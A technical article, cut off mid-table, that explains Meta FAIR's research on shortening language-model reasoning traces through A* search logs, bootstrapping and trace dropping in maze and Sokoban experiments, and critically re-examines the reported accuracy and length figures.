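# Shortening and Hiding Reasoning Traces: Meta FAIR's Work from Searchformer to Token Assorted

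## What a reasoning trace is and why FAIR tried to shorten it

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For example, a model adding three prices may write out two additions before it gives the total, and those additions are the trace. Traces usually improve answers, but they also make them slower and more expensive because the model has to produce every word. Between February 2024 and February 2025, a group at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, published three papers on getting the benefit of a trace from fewer words. The group began with small models and puzzles, where a simple program can check every answer, and later moved to math problems in ordinary English.

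### Tokens, transformers and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a chatbot, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained models from scratch without any English text, using a small artificial vocabulary with tokens for coordinates, costs and a few commands.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its tokens through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets one position use information from others. In the part of the network that generates text, a position can use only what came before it. The network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

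Next-token training adjusts the model's numerical weights until those probabilities fit a body of example text. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty. The same procedure works for mazes, algebra or any other text, and the model learns to produce text like its examples. A researcher can therefore shorten the traces considerably just by changing the examples, which is mostly what the FAIR group did.

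Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on an already trained model, usually with a narrower set of examples.

To sample text from a trained model, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker. Because the draws are random, one model can give many different traces and answers to the same question. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives the same one each time. The variety matters because a model can only produce a shorter trace than the ones it learned from if it writes more than one.

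A reasoning trace in ordinary language is often called a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularized the idea in 2022 by putting worked examples in the prompt, which led the model to write out its own steps. Other researchers put the steps in the training data, as the FAIR papers do. In the maze experiments, the trace is a log of a search algorithm's steps rather than prose.

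### A* search in words

The algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding a lowest-cost path. It keeps a frontier of places it has discovered but not yet explored from, and a closed set of places it has finished with. For each place, it records the cost of the best route found so far from the start, and a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. For mazes, Lehnert and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the goal, ignoring walls.

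At each step, A* takes the frontier place with the lowest sum of the two numbers, moves it to the closed set and adds its neighbours to the frontier. It skips any neighbour it has already found, unless the new route there is shorter. When the place it takes is the goal, it traces the route back to the start and stops.

The paper uses a three-by-three maze as its illustration, with squares labeled by column and row. The start is (0,2) and the goal is (1,0), so the start has a cost of 0 and an estimate of 3. A wall leaves only one way out, to (0,1), which has cost 1 and estimate 2. From there A* discovers (0,0) and (1,1), both with cost 2 and estimate 1. In the example, A* breaks the tie by exploring (0,0) and discovers the goal next to it, with cost 3 and estimate 0. The search ends with a three-step path. The log includes (1,1) even though A* never explores it.

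Full-size problems share two features with this toy case. First, A* can face ties, as it did here when it could just as well have gone through (1,1), so the same maze can have several correct logs and several correct answers. Second, a log records everything the algorithm looked at, including squares that turn out not to matter, like the leftover one here. In a large maze, those can far outnumber the squares on the path.

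How much unnecessary searching A* does depends on its heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal. If the heuristic never overestimates that distance, A* always finds a shortest path. The Manhattan distance meets this condition because walls can only make the path longer. But it is a crude estimate, so A* explores dead ends that it would avoid with a better one. A model trained on A* logs could therefore learn to search less than A* does.

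### Why traces help, and what length costs

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential computation it can do before it emits a token. A hard maze takes more steps to solve than an easy one, but a model that must give the first move immediately has the same number of layers for both. A reasoning trace loosens this limit because each token the model writes becomes input that the next pass can build on. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the theoretical work on this as showing that chain of thought increases a model's effective depth. As a rough picture, a model with 12 layers that writes 100 trace tokens can base its answer on something like 1,200 sequential layers of computation.

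Lehnert and colleagues point out that methods for getting a model to write out its thinking can also make its answers worse, and that a method may work on one kind of reasoning but fail on another.

The model writes a trace one token at a time, and each token needs its own run through the network. The user therefore waits roughly in proportion to the trace's length, and the operator pays for the computing time. Attention adds to the computation because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a trace ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

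Adding search logs to the training data made the sequences that Lehnert and colleagues' models had to generate between 10 and 100 times longer. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model of this kind wrote more than 1,500 trace tokens on average in 30-by-30 mazes.

A good part of that length seems to be wasted, on dead ends and bookkeeping in a search log and on the words that hold sentences together in English prose. Su and colleagues argue in *Token Assorted* that much of the text in a chain of thought serves this connecting purpose and carries little of the reasoning.

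That argument is plausible, but a word that tells a human reader nothing still gives the model another pass through its layers. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that filler tokens, which have no content, let transformers solve some artificial tasks that they could not otherwise solve. So researchers can't tell which parts of a trace are dispensable just by reading it, and have to cut parts and see how the answers change.

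### Select, drop, encode

The three papers shorten traces in different ways. *Beyond A\**, which came out in February 2024, selects short traces for training. Lucas Lehnert, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, DiJia Su, Qinqing Zheng, Paul McVay, Michael Rabbat and Yuandong Tian, all at FAIR, wrote the paper. They presented it that year at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and then at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). They first trained a model on tasks, full A* logs and the resulting plans. They call this a "search-augmented" model, and later work calls it a complete-trace model. They had it write several logs for each training task, kept the ones that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan, and fine-tuned the model on those. This is bootstrapping, in that the model learns from its own best output. The resulting model, Searchformer,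 solved puzzles in fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from.

*Dualformer*, by Su, Sukhbaatar, Rabbat, Tian and Zheng, followed in October 2024 and was a poster at ICLR in April 2025. Su and colleagues saw two problems with Searchformer. It always wrote a long trace before answering, which bootstrapping could shorten only with much more computing, and its samples were too similar. So they randomly dropped parts of the A* log during training, and sometimes all of it. A single model can then answer without a trace (fast mode), answer with one (slow mode), or select either mode automatically (auto mode). The names fast and slow come from the distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking that Daniel Kahneman made famous. In fast mode, Dualformer did much better than the fair comparison, a solution-only model trained on tasks and final plans without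 traces.

Su, Hanlin Zhu, Yingchen Xu, Jiantao Jiao, Tian and Zheng released *Token Assorted* in February 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. Zhu and Jiao were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Xu was at both Meta and University College London. In their method, a separate network encodes the opening of a written trace as a shorter sequence of latent codes, which are new vocabulary items that each stand for a chunk of text and have no meaning in ordinary language. The rest of the trace stays in words. *Token Assorted* reports shorter traces and higher scores.

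Tian, Su and Zheng co-wrote all three papers. Tian has left Meta and co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Meta's undated staff profiles, *DiJia (Andy) Su* and *Qinqing Zheng*, list Su at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Zheng at FAIR.

### Accuracy and legibility

Shortening a trace can make the model less accurate, the trace less legible, or both. Accuracy is easier to judge. A maze plan may be optimal, longer than necessary, or invalid because it runs through a wall, and the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. For several of their measures, the FAIR researchers sampled 64 answers to each task and counted a success if at least one was right. This best-of-64 score is much more lenient than grading a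 single answer.

Accuracy in this sense doesn't measure the trace. In the *Dualformer* experiments, Su and colleagues scored each plan regardless of what the model had written before it, so a model could fill its trace with nonsense and still get full marks.

Someone who wants to check the model's work, and not only its answer, needs a legible trace. Legibility covers three qualities, though people tend to speak of it as one, and a trace can have any of the three without the others.

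A trace is readable if its notation is known and each entry refers to something the reader can find in the task. It is valid if its steps follow the procedure it imitates, which is A* for a search log and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and algebra for a written solution. A log that closes a square that never entered the frontier can be perfectly readable, but it is not valid. Searchformer's training could have let such logs through, because the filter that selected short logs checked their length and the final plan, but not whether A* would allow each step.

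A model uses its trace if its answer depends on what the trace contains. Suppose a model writes a readable, valid A* log but would have given the same path after a log from a different maze. The log is then not the reason for the answer. Conversely, a correct answer may depend on every one of a model's latent codes even though no person can read any of them.

These properties also need different tests. A parser or a patient human can tell whether a trace is readable. Checking whether it is valid requires a program that replays the steps against the rules, which is easy to write for A* and much harder for mathematics in English. Reading the trace cannot show whether the model used it, so someone has to change the trace, let the model continue from the altered version, and see whether the answer changes.

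## Writing A* search out as training text

As A* runs, it adds squares to the frontier and moves them to the closed set. Lehnert and colleagues had their A* program record each of these changes and used the record as training text for a model.

Every training example has a prompt, which describes the task, and a response, which the model learns to write. For the three-by-three maze, the prompt is *start* 0 2, then *goal* 1 0, then the token *wall* and two coordinates for each wall square. The response gives the log and then the plan. Special tokens mark the beginning and end of each part, so the model can mark where its response ends.

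### The three-by-three maze, token by token

The log consists of clauses, and in a maze each clause has five tokens. The first is *create* if A* has added a square to the frontier, or *close* if it has moved one to the closed set. The next two are the square's column and row. The fourth is the cost of the route from the start, and the fifth is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. Both cost tokens start with the letter c, so a cost of 3 (c3) and a coordinate of 3 (3) are separate vocabulary items.

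| Clause | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Puts the start in the frontier, with an estimated three steps to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores from the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Finds the only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores from (0,1) |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Finds one new neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Finds another, with the same cost and estimate |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie by exploring from (0,0) |
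| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Takes the goal from the frontier and stops |

Five create clauses and four close clauses (there is none for the leftover square, (1,1)) make a trace of 45 tokens.

The plan comes next. It uses 12 tokens to list the squares on the path, each as the token *plan* and two coordinates: plan 0 2, plan 0 1, plan 0 0, plan 1 0. Including a start token and an end token, the complete-trace model has to write 59 tokens for this maze, while the solution-only model has to write 14.

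Lehnert and colleagues designed the format so that the prompt and the log so far determine the next token, at least when A* breaks ties by a fixed rule. Most steps are easy. The cost in a create clause is one more than the cost in the latest close clause, and the estimate takes two subtractions from the goal's coordinates. Choosing the next square to close is harder, because the model has to find the lowest sum of cost and estimate among all squares created but not yet closed, and the right entry may be hundreds of tokens back.

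A reader can work out which square led to which, even though the log doesn't record it directly, because the create clauses for a square's neighbours come right after that square's close clause. The goal came from (0,0), which came from (0,1), which came from the start. So the path is already in the text by the time the model starts writing the plan. A solution-only model has to find the same path from only the prompt and the squares it has already written.

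### Fixed and random tie-breaking

Lehnert and colleagues made two versions of the data. In the deterministic version, A* lists neighbours in a fixed order and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one correct log and one correct plan. Scoring is then a simple check of whether the model's response matches the program's output token for token.

In the randomized version, A* shuffles the neighbours and breaks ties at random. It still follows its cost calculations, so every run ends in an optimal plan, but the runs differ. In the small maze, it could create (1,1) before (0,0), or go through (1,1) instead of (0,0). It could also explore (0,0), find the goal, and then close (1,1) before the goal, because both have a total of 3. That run would be equally correct but at least five tokens longer.

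A model trained on the randomized logs learns the randomness too. If A* chooses between two squares with equal probability, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving each a probability of one half. Sampling from it repeatedly should therefore produce different logs for the same maze, some shorter than others. Bootstrapping depends on this variation because it selects the shorter logs. A model that had perfectly learned the deterministic logs would write the same log for a given maze every time, so there would be no shorter ones to select.

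### From mazes to Sokoban

The researchers made each maze by turning 30 to 50 percent of the squares into walls and picking a random start and goal. They then ran A* and kept the maze only if the shortest path had at least as many steps as the maze was wide, which removed the trivial cases. No test maze appeared in the training set.

The second task was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares called docks. The worker can't pull, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Lehnert and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall squares inside. The grid is much smaller than a 30-by-30 maze, but A* has to search over arrangements of the worker and both boxes, and there are far more arrangements than squares.

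The clauses are therefore longer. The first one in the paper's example, "create worker 2 3 box 2 4 box 3 4 c0 c3", has 12 tokens, while a maze clause has five. Later clauses apparently leave out a box once it has reached a dock, since the final clause includes only the worker.

That example also shows why Sokoban logs get so long. The heuristic matches each box to its closest dock and adds up the distances, but it doesn't count the worker's walking between pushes. Its estimate at the start is 3, but the shortest solution costs 12. In the three-by-three maze, the estimate was exact at every square. With a heuristic this far off, this puzzle's log runs to 2,583 tokens, while its plan has 13 entries.

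### The model and the loss

The models are encoder-decoder transformers adapted from Google's T5 design. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. The decoder generates the response using those vectors and the tokens it has already generated. Lehnert and colleagues trained models with about 15, 46 and 175 million parameters (adjustable weights), plus one with about 750 million for Sokoban. The smallest model has six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, and the largest has 16 in each.

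The training penalty is the usual −log *p* for each token, with one change. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *m* tokens, the loss is

ℓ(x, y) = −(1/(m − 1)) · Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ), summed over i from 1 to m − 1

and the training program minimizes the average of ℓ over all examples. There are *m* − 1 terms because the model doesn't have to predict the opening token.

Dividing by *m* − 1 is a change that gives each example equal weight, so a single token in a long log counts for little. Without the division, a log of 5,000 tokens would count about fifty times as much as a response of 100 tokens. Lehnert and colleagues chose this to give shorter responses more emphasis, which suits the project's later attempts to shorten responses further.

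The formula also gives the plan a smaller share of the weight as the search log grows relative to the plan. In the small maze, the 12 plan tokens carry 12/58 of the weight, or about a fifth. In a 30-by-30 maze with a 1,500-token log and a 30-step path, the plan carries about 6 percent. So nearly all of a complete-trace model's training goes to imitating the search, while a solution-only model's goes almost entirely to the path.

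### Mazes with and without traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained solution-only and complete-trace models on 50,000, 100,000, 500,000 and one million mazes. With the deterministic data, most of the complete-trace models did better than the solution-only model, which matched the worst of them only when the training set was large. The gap was widest with 100,000 or fewer examples, where the solution-only scores fell sharply and the complete-trace scores stayed fairly high.

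The complete-trace models had to produce the log as well as the plan, and a response counted as correct only if every token in both matched. The models reproduced logs and plans of thousands of tokens without error on more than 90 percent of the test mazes. For a response of 2,000 tokens, that would require an error rate of about one token in 19,000 if errors were independent. Lehnert and colleagues had reason to expect worse, because a model builds on its own output, so one early mistake could lead to more errors later.

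A log that exactly matches the program's output is also a valid A* run. Exact matching doesn't work for randomized data, because there is no single correct log to compare with. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses similar maze models to study the separate question of whether such logs follow A*'s rules.

Exact matching is also a little unfair to the solution-only model. If a maze has two shortest paths, the tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as correct, and the solution-only model isn't trained on the search where that rule applies. The randomized experiments avoid this problem by accepting any optimal plan. Here the researchers used the best-of-64 score and found the same pattern. The smallest complete-trace model, with 15 million parameters, beat the solution-only model with 175 million, especially on small training sets. Making the solution-only models larger didn't reliably improve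 their scores. For the complete-trace models, size made a difference only with 50,000 examples.

The solution-only model came close to the others in ten-by-ten mazes but fell behind quickly as the mazes grew. Su and colleagues later measured this in *Dualformer*, training 15-million-parameter models on 100,000 examples from the same maze data and testing them on 1,000 new mazes. The percentages are the share of mazes for which at least one of 64 sampled plans was optimal.

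| Maze size | Average trace length | Complete-trace model | Solution-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 495 tokens | 94.6% | 72.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 851 tokens | 98.3% | 56.3% |
| 25 × 25 | 1,208 tokens | 95.2% | 39.7% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,538 tokens | 93.3% | 30.0% |

The solution-only model found a valid path in 54.1 percent of the largest mazes, though many of these paths were longer than necessary. The complete-trace model found one in 95.9 percent.

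Lehnert and colleagues describe the complete-trace models as needing ten times fewer training sequences, which is true if we count mazes. But their responses are more than ten times as long, so 100,000 of them contain at least about as many tokens as a million plans. All the maze models trained for 400,000 steps with 16 examples each, so the complete-trace models processed far more response text and used more computing. Training on traces seems to help a model learn more from each maze, but it is much less clear that it helps a model learn more from each hour of computing. The second comparison is arguably the one that matters here, because a program can generate new mazes with almost no effort.

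### Sokoban before bootstrapping

The traces helped much less in Sokoban. Lehnert and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 puzzles and tested it on 200 new ones, again with 64 attempts at each. A puzzle counts as "solved" if at least one attempt gave a working plan, and as "optimal" if at least one gave a shortest plan.

| Parameters | Solution-only: solved | Solution-only: optimal | Complete-trace: solved | Complete-trace: optimal |
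|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| About 750 million | 96.5% | 92.2% | – | – |

The test set has 200 puzzles, so each is worth half a percentage point. The advantage in optimal plans is therefore about eight puzzles for the 45-million-parameter models and six for the 175-million-parameter models. The largest solution-only model scores one point below a complete-trace model less than a quarter of its size, but that gap is two puzzles and within the reported margins of error, so it would be safer to call the two models equal.

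When any valid solution counts, the advantage of training on traces disappears at 175 million parameters, where the solution-only model solves slightly more puzzles. Traces seem to help more with finding the shortest solution than with finding any solution.

Even the complete-trace model often failed on a single attempt. With 45 million parameters, it produced an optimal plan in 56.3 percent of its responses. When it had 64 tries per puzzle, it found an optimal plan for 90.8 percent of puzzles. A* with this heuristic always finds an optimal plan, so the other 43.7 percent of responses must have departed from the algorithm or failed to finish properly.

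Imitation didn't shorten the search, either. For each puzzle, the researchers divided the length of the A* log by the length of the model's log, then averaged the results. A value above 1 would mean the model searched less than A*. For optimal plans, the value was 0.919 for the smaller complete-trace model and 0.933 for the larger one, so both wrote slightly longer logs than A* on average.

### Why the traces helped

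Lehnert and colleagues explain the results by the complete-trace model's ability to search for longer when a maze is harder, with each step building on steps it has already written down. A solution-only model has to learn to predict the solution directly from the maze's description. With limited data, many of the patterns it learns will be spurious, holding in the training mazes but failing in new ones.

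The maze results fit this explanation well. Spurious links should do the most damage when there are few examples and many possible mazes, which is where the solution-only models did worst. With 100,000 mazes, 400,000 training steps repeat the data 64 times, giving the model plenty of opportunity to memorize. Su and colleagues also suspect memorization, because their solution-only model averaged fewer than two different correct plans in 64 attempts.

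However, another group at FAIR got good results without any traces. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) kept the plain maze-and-path data and changed the training task. It hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere in the sequence, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. The model therefore has to predict squares many steps ahead, and also backwards from the goal. On the deterministic 30-by-30 mazes from the Searchformer data, a model with 8 million parameters found the right path 85.5 percent of the time. Nolte and colleagues report 70.2 percent for Lehnert's 175-million-parameter model with A* traces.

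I would not read too much into the 15-point difference.

Nolte and colleagues checked only the path, while Lehnert and colleagues, in their deterministic experiments, marked a response wrong if any token in the log was wrong. If the 70.2 percent comes from that stricter test, the model with traces may have found the right path more often than that. The figure is also well below the 90 percent quoted earlier, perhaps because the training set was smaller. Nolte and colleagues also trained for up to 3,000 passes through 100,000 mazes, compared with 64 passes for Lehnert and colleagues.

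The 85.5 percent result is still hard to reconcile with a simple version of the computation-on-demand explanation. A small network that writes only the path can evidently solve most of these mazes, so a shortage of layers can't be the main reason the solution-only models failed. Nolte and colleagues blame next-token training, drawing on work by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). During training, the model always sees the correct path up to the current square, and the next step is often easy because a corridor has only one way forward. The model can get most tokens right by following corridors, and it learns little about the few squares where it has to choose a branch.

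Nolte and colleagues compared the two training tasks directly on a separate set of mazes with only one possible path, using models with 8 million parameters. On 20-by-20 mazes, next-token training reached 20.6 percent and the fill-in task reached 100 percent. So A* logs look like one of several remedies for a weakness of next-token training on paths. They are still useful because most language models train on next tokens, and using the logs doesn't require changing that method.

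### The 10,000-token limit

The traces required the most computing resources in Sokoban, where some reached almost 100,000 tokens. These didn't fit into GPU memory, so Lehnert and colleagues kept only puzzles with sequences of at most 10,000 tokens. Even then, the 175-million-parameter model needed 64 GPUs, and its training sequences were much longer than those used to train Llama 2, Meta's 2023 large language model.

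The limit also applied to the test puzzles, so the Sokoban scores cover only puzzles that A* solves with a fairly short search. The excluded puzzles are the ones where shortening the trace would save the most tokens. Including them might also have changed the comparison between the two kinds of model, though it is hard to guess in which direction. The solution-only model could have fallen further behind, as it did in larger mazes. But the complete-trace model could have made more mistakes when generating a trace of 50,000 tokens. There is some sign of this in the results below the limit, where all the models found optimal plans more often for puzzles that needed less search.

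Lehnert and colleagues warn that log length may grow exponentially with the length of the optimal plan, in which case more memory would allow only slightly longer plans. They suggest starting with easy puzzles, shortening the model's traces on those, and then moving on to harder ones. They also suggest giving A* a better heuristic to shorten its logs.

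## Training a model on its own shortest correct traces

The complete-trace models learned to imitate A*, so they searched about as much as A* does, and in Sokoban slightly more. To get below that, Lehnert and colleagues turned the model's own output into new training data and kept only the traces that were both successful and short. They used the 45-million-parameter Sokoban model and this loop:

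1. Sample 32 responses, each with a log and a plan, for every one of the 100,000 training puzzles.
2. Among the responses that end in an optimal plan, find the shortest, measured in tokens.
3. If it is shorter than the A* response in the original training data, put it in the new training set. Otherwise, put the original A* response there.
4. Fine-tune the model on the new set for 10,000 steps.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, for three rounds in all.

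Checking a plan is easy because the original A* run already gave the lowest possible cost. Without the fallback in step 3, puzzles on which all 32 attempts failed would drop out of the training set, which would then shift toward easy puzzles.

The loop is a form of expert iteration. Anthony and colleagues introduced that method in 2017, training a neural network to imitate the moves of a slower tree search that the same network guided. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) did something similar with language models. It fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning whenever the model reached the right answer, but it did not select for length.

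### How lucky runs become a shorter search

The model learned from randomized A* logs, so some of its runs reach the goal sooner than others by chance. The shortest correct trace from 32 attempts will often be shorter than the single A* run in the training data.

Training on the shortest traces can help because the puzzle determines which of two tied states leads to a shorter search. A* can't tell the two apart, since it looks only at their costs and estimates. The model has the whole puzzle in its prompt, so after seeing many choices that shortened the search, it can learn which layouts favour which choice and break ties better than it would at random.

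Better tie-breaking can shorten an A* log only so much. The heuristic in Sokoban never changes by more than one when the worker takes a step, because a step moves at most one box by one square. With such a heuristic, A* must explore every state whose cost plus estimate is below the cost of the optimal plan, so tie-breaking can save work only on states where the sum equals that cost. Each puzzle therefore has a shortest legal log, and a model that produces a shorter one must have left out something that A* requires.

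### Results in Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues tested the model after each round on the same 200 puzzles as before, with 64 responses per puzzle.

| Model | Optimal plan in at least one of 64 | Working plan in at least one of 64 | Single responses ending in an optimal plan | Improved length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-trace | 90.8% | 92.5% | 56.3% | 0.919 |
| Round 1 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 62.2% | 1.062 |
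| Round 2 | 93.4% | 96.0% | 62.4% | 1.181 |
| Round 3 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 60.1% | 1.343 |

Shortening the traces didn't make the model less accurate. Accuracy rose from 90.8 to 93.7 percent, but that is a difference of about six puzzles, and both figures have a margin of error of 1.6 points. Nearly all of the rise came in the first round, while the traces got shorter in all three. The final model does about as well as the solution-only model with about 750 million parameters, which found optimal plans for 92.2 percent of the puzzles.

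The third round did less well when measured by single responses. The share ending in an optimal plan fell from 62.4 to 60.1 percent, and the share ending in a plan that worked but was too long rose to 4.4 percent, double what it was before bootstrapping. Lehnert and colleagues found that the traces in the responses with overlong plans were longer than A*'s, which suggests that the model's searches went astray rather than stopped too early.

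### Why 1.343 and 26.8 percent are different measures

The headline result is that the final model's traces were 26.8 percent shorter than A*'s. To get this figure, Lehnert and colleagues took the responses that ended in an optimal plan, averaged their lengths for each puzzle, and then averaged over puzzles. The result was 3,094 tokens, against 4,222 for A*. (An earlier workshop version by Lehnert and colleagues reported a reduction of up to 12.7 percent.)

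The improved length ratio (ILR) in the table compares the lengths puzzle by puzzle:

ILR = (1/n) · Σ t*ᵢ / tᵢ, summed over the n puzzles with an optimal plan

Here t*ᵢ is the length of the A* log for puzzle i, and tᵢ is the length of the shortest trace the model generated for it in 64 attempts. A second version of the ratio covers all puzzles with a working plan, optimal or not, and is 1.292 after the third round.

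A ratio of 1.343 means that A*'s logs were 34.3 percent longer than the model's, or that the model's were about 25.5 percent shorter. That is close to 26.8 percent, but the two measures can easily differ. If the model halves a 1,000-token log and leaves an 8,000-token log as it was, the two ratios are 2 and 1, so the ILR is 1.5, which looks like a big improvement. But the average length falls only from 4,500 to 4,250 tokens, less than 6 percent. The ILR gives every puzzle equal weight, while the average length depends mostly on the hard puzzles, which have longer logs.

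The definition's use of the shortest trace is a bit puzzling. In dozens of attempts, a model that imitates A* well should usually write at least one log shorter than A*'s. Its ratio should then be above 1 before any bootstrapping, but the reported value is 0.919. The caption of the results table describes an average over successful responses, so the published ratios may use average lengths instead. If so, 1.343 is more impressive than the definition suggests.

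### The re-measurement

In the *Dualformer* paper, Su and colleagues tested the bootstrapped models again, this time on 1,000 puzzles. They averaged the trace length over all 64 responses to each puzzle, regardless of how good the plan was.

| Model | Average trace, all responses | Optimal plan in at least one of 64 | Optimal plan in at least three of 64 | Different correct plans per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
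| Complete-trace | 3,600 tokens | 92.9% | 84.4% | 2.91 |
| Round 1 | 3,785 tokens | 94.4% | 91.2% | 2.19 |
| Round 2 | 3,507 tokens | 94.9% | 91.5% | 2.27 |
| Round 3 | 3,283 tokens | 94.5% | 91.4% | 2.48 |

By this measure, the first round made the traces 5 percent longer, and all three rounds together made them only about 9 percent shorter.

Most of the gap between 9 and 26.8 percent probably comes from the unsuccessful responses. About 40 percent of the final model's responses in the original test didn't end in an optimal plan. The 26.8 percent figure excludes them, and the loop never trains the model to shorten them, because it only selects from successes. In an invented example, 60 percent of responses succeed with an average of 3,000 tokens and the rest fail with an average of 4,500, for an overall average of 3,600. If bootstrapping cuts the successful ones to an average of 2,200 and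 doesn't change the failed ones, successful traces get 27 percent shorter, but the overall average falls by only 13 percent.

The evidence that failed runs stay long is incomplete. Lehnert and colleagues show it for runs whose plans work but aren't optimal, which are less than 5 percent of responses. They don't give lengths for the much larger group with no working plan.

The two percentages also have different baselines, since the 9 percent is relative to the complete-trace model and the 26.8 percent is relative to A*. The puzzles may differ in difficulty too. The complete-trace model averaged 3,600 tokens on the 1,000 puzzles, while A* averaged 4,222 on the original 200.

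The 26.8 percent figure is the relevant one for judging whether the model can find an optimal plan with less searching. The 9 percent figure is the right one for estimating token costs, because the operator also pays for failed responses and can't tell in advance which ones will fail.

Reliability looks better in the re-measurement. The share of puzzles with at least three optimal plans rose from 84.4 to 91.2 percent in the first round. That is a difference of 68 puzzles out of 1,000, which is much harder to attribute to noise than six out of 200. But the same round cut the number of different correct plans per puzzle by a quarter. That may become a problem over many rounds, since the loop can only select among responses that differ.

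### What the loop costs

Each round requires 32 responses for each of 100,000 puzzles, or 3.2 million responses, so three rounds require 9.6 million. At the average lengths Su and colleagues measured, those responses total roughly 35 billion tokens. The loop discards at least 31 of every 32 responses. Su and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation and offer trace dropping as an alternative that takes less, since it needs one training run and no sampling.

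The fine-tuning adds 30,000 training steps. Lehnert and colleagues list 80,000 steps for the Sokoban models before bootstrapping, while Su and colleagues list 800,000. One of the numbers could be a mistake, or Su and colleagues may have trained their own version of the model for longer.

The discrepancy affects how to read the accuracy gains. If the original training took 80,000 steps, bootstrapping added over a third more training, which might alone explain some of the improvement. If it took 800,000, the extra is under 4 percent and hardly matters. Fine-tuning a model for the same 30,000 steps on the original A* logs would have settled this, but Lehnert and colleagues report no such comparison.

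### "Fewer search steps than A*"

Lehnert and colleagues say Searchformer found a way to plan in fewer search steps than A*, but they measured tokens. In Sokoban, fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean fewer steps, because clauses get shorter as boxes reach the docks, from 12 tokens with both boxes still to place to nine with one and six with none. A model could therefore produce a shorter trace with the same number of steps if more of those steps were in states where a box is already in place.

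Fewer steps also wouldn't make the model faster than A*. A search program handles a step with a few simple operations, while the model has to run its full network for every token of the clause describing that step. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that their results are far from competitive with conventional solvers.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to comparing Searchformer's output length with A*'s. They argue that shorter output doesn't make the model "more optimal" than A*, which is provably optimal for this kind of search. They are right that the two do different jobs. A* explores as much as it does partly because it has to rule out every better plan before it stops, which is how it guarantees an optimal one. Searchformer can search less because it gives no such guarantee, and about 40 percent of its individual responses miss the optimal plan.

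The model had not seen the test puzzles before, and it wrote optimal plans for most of them after search traces that were clearly shorter on average than A*'s. So it had learned something about which parts of a search it could skip, which it would not have learned by copying A*.

It is less clear what the model skipped, because the loop selects for an optimal plan and a short log whether or not the steps are legal. A response can enter the training set even if the model fails to close a state or creates one that isn't next to any state it has explored. An omission that saves tokens makes the response more likely to be selected, and the next round then trains the model to make that omission more often.

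An optimal plan at the end is weak evidence that the log was sound. The solution-only model of the same size found optimal plans for 86.8 percent of the puzzles without writing a log, so a model can evidently reach the right plan after a bad log. Zelikman and colleagues had a related problem in *STaR*, where poor reasoning could still reach the right answer on tasks with only a few possible answers, and they left open how to filter it out. *Beyond Semantics* reports that maze models trained only on correct A* logs still wrote invalid logs before correct plans, and that rewarding only the answers in further training didn't make the logs more valid.

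For Sokoban, a program could replay each log or compare its length with that of the shortest legal log. Lehnert and colleagues report neither check, so the shorter traces could come from better tie-breaking, skipped steps, or both. They write that the bootstrapped model no longer imitates A*, but they also write in their conclusion that it robustly follows the steps of a symbolic planner. Su and colleagues noticed that Searchformer's shorter traces only sketch the search, which is partly why they tried deleting parts of the log on purpose.

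## Dropping parts of the trace at random

Bootstrapping involves sampling millions of responses to find which parts of a search log are unnecessary. Su and colleagues instead chose which parts could be dropped and deleted them at random from the training logs. They took the idea partly from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units of a network so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

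Dualformer has the same architecture and size as the baseline models, about 15 million parameters for mazes and 46 million for Sokoban. It also trains on the same 100,000 logs per task, generated by A* with random tie-breaking.

### Four levels of dropping

A program can remove three things from an A* log without changing the plan: the close clauses, the two cost tokens in each clause, and the create clauses. Su and colleagues combine these removals into four levels, each of which removes more than the one before. The levels change the log of the three-by-three maze as follows.

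| Level | What goes | What remains | Tokens |
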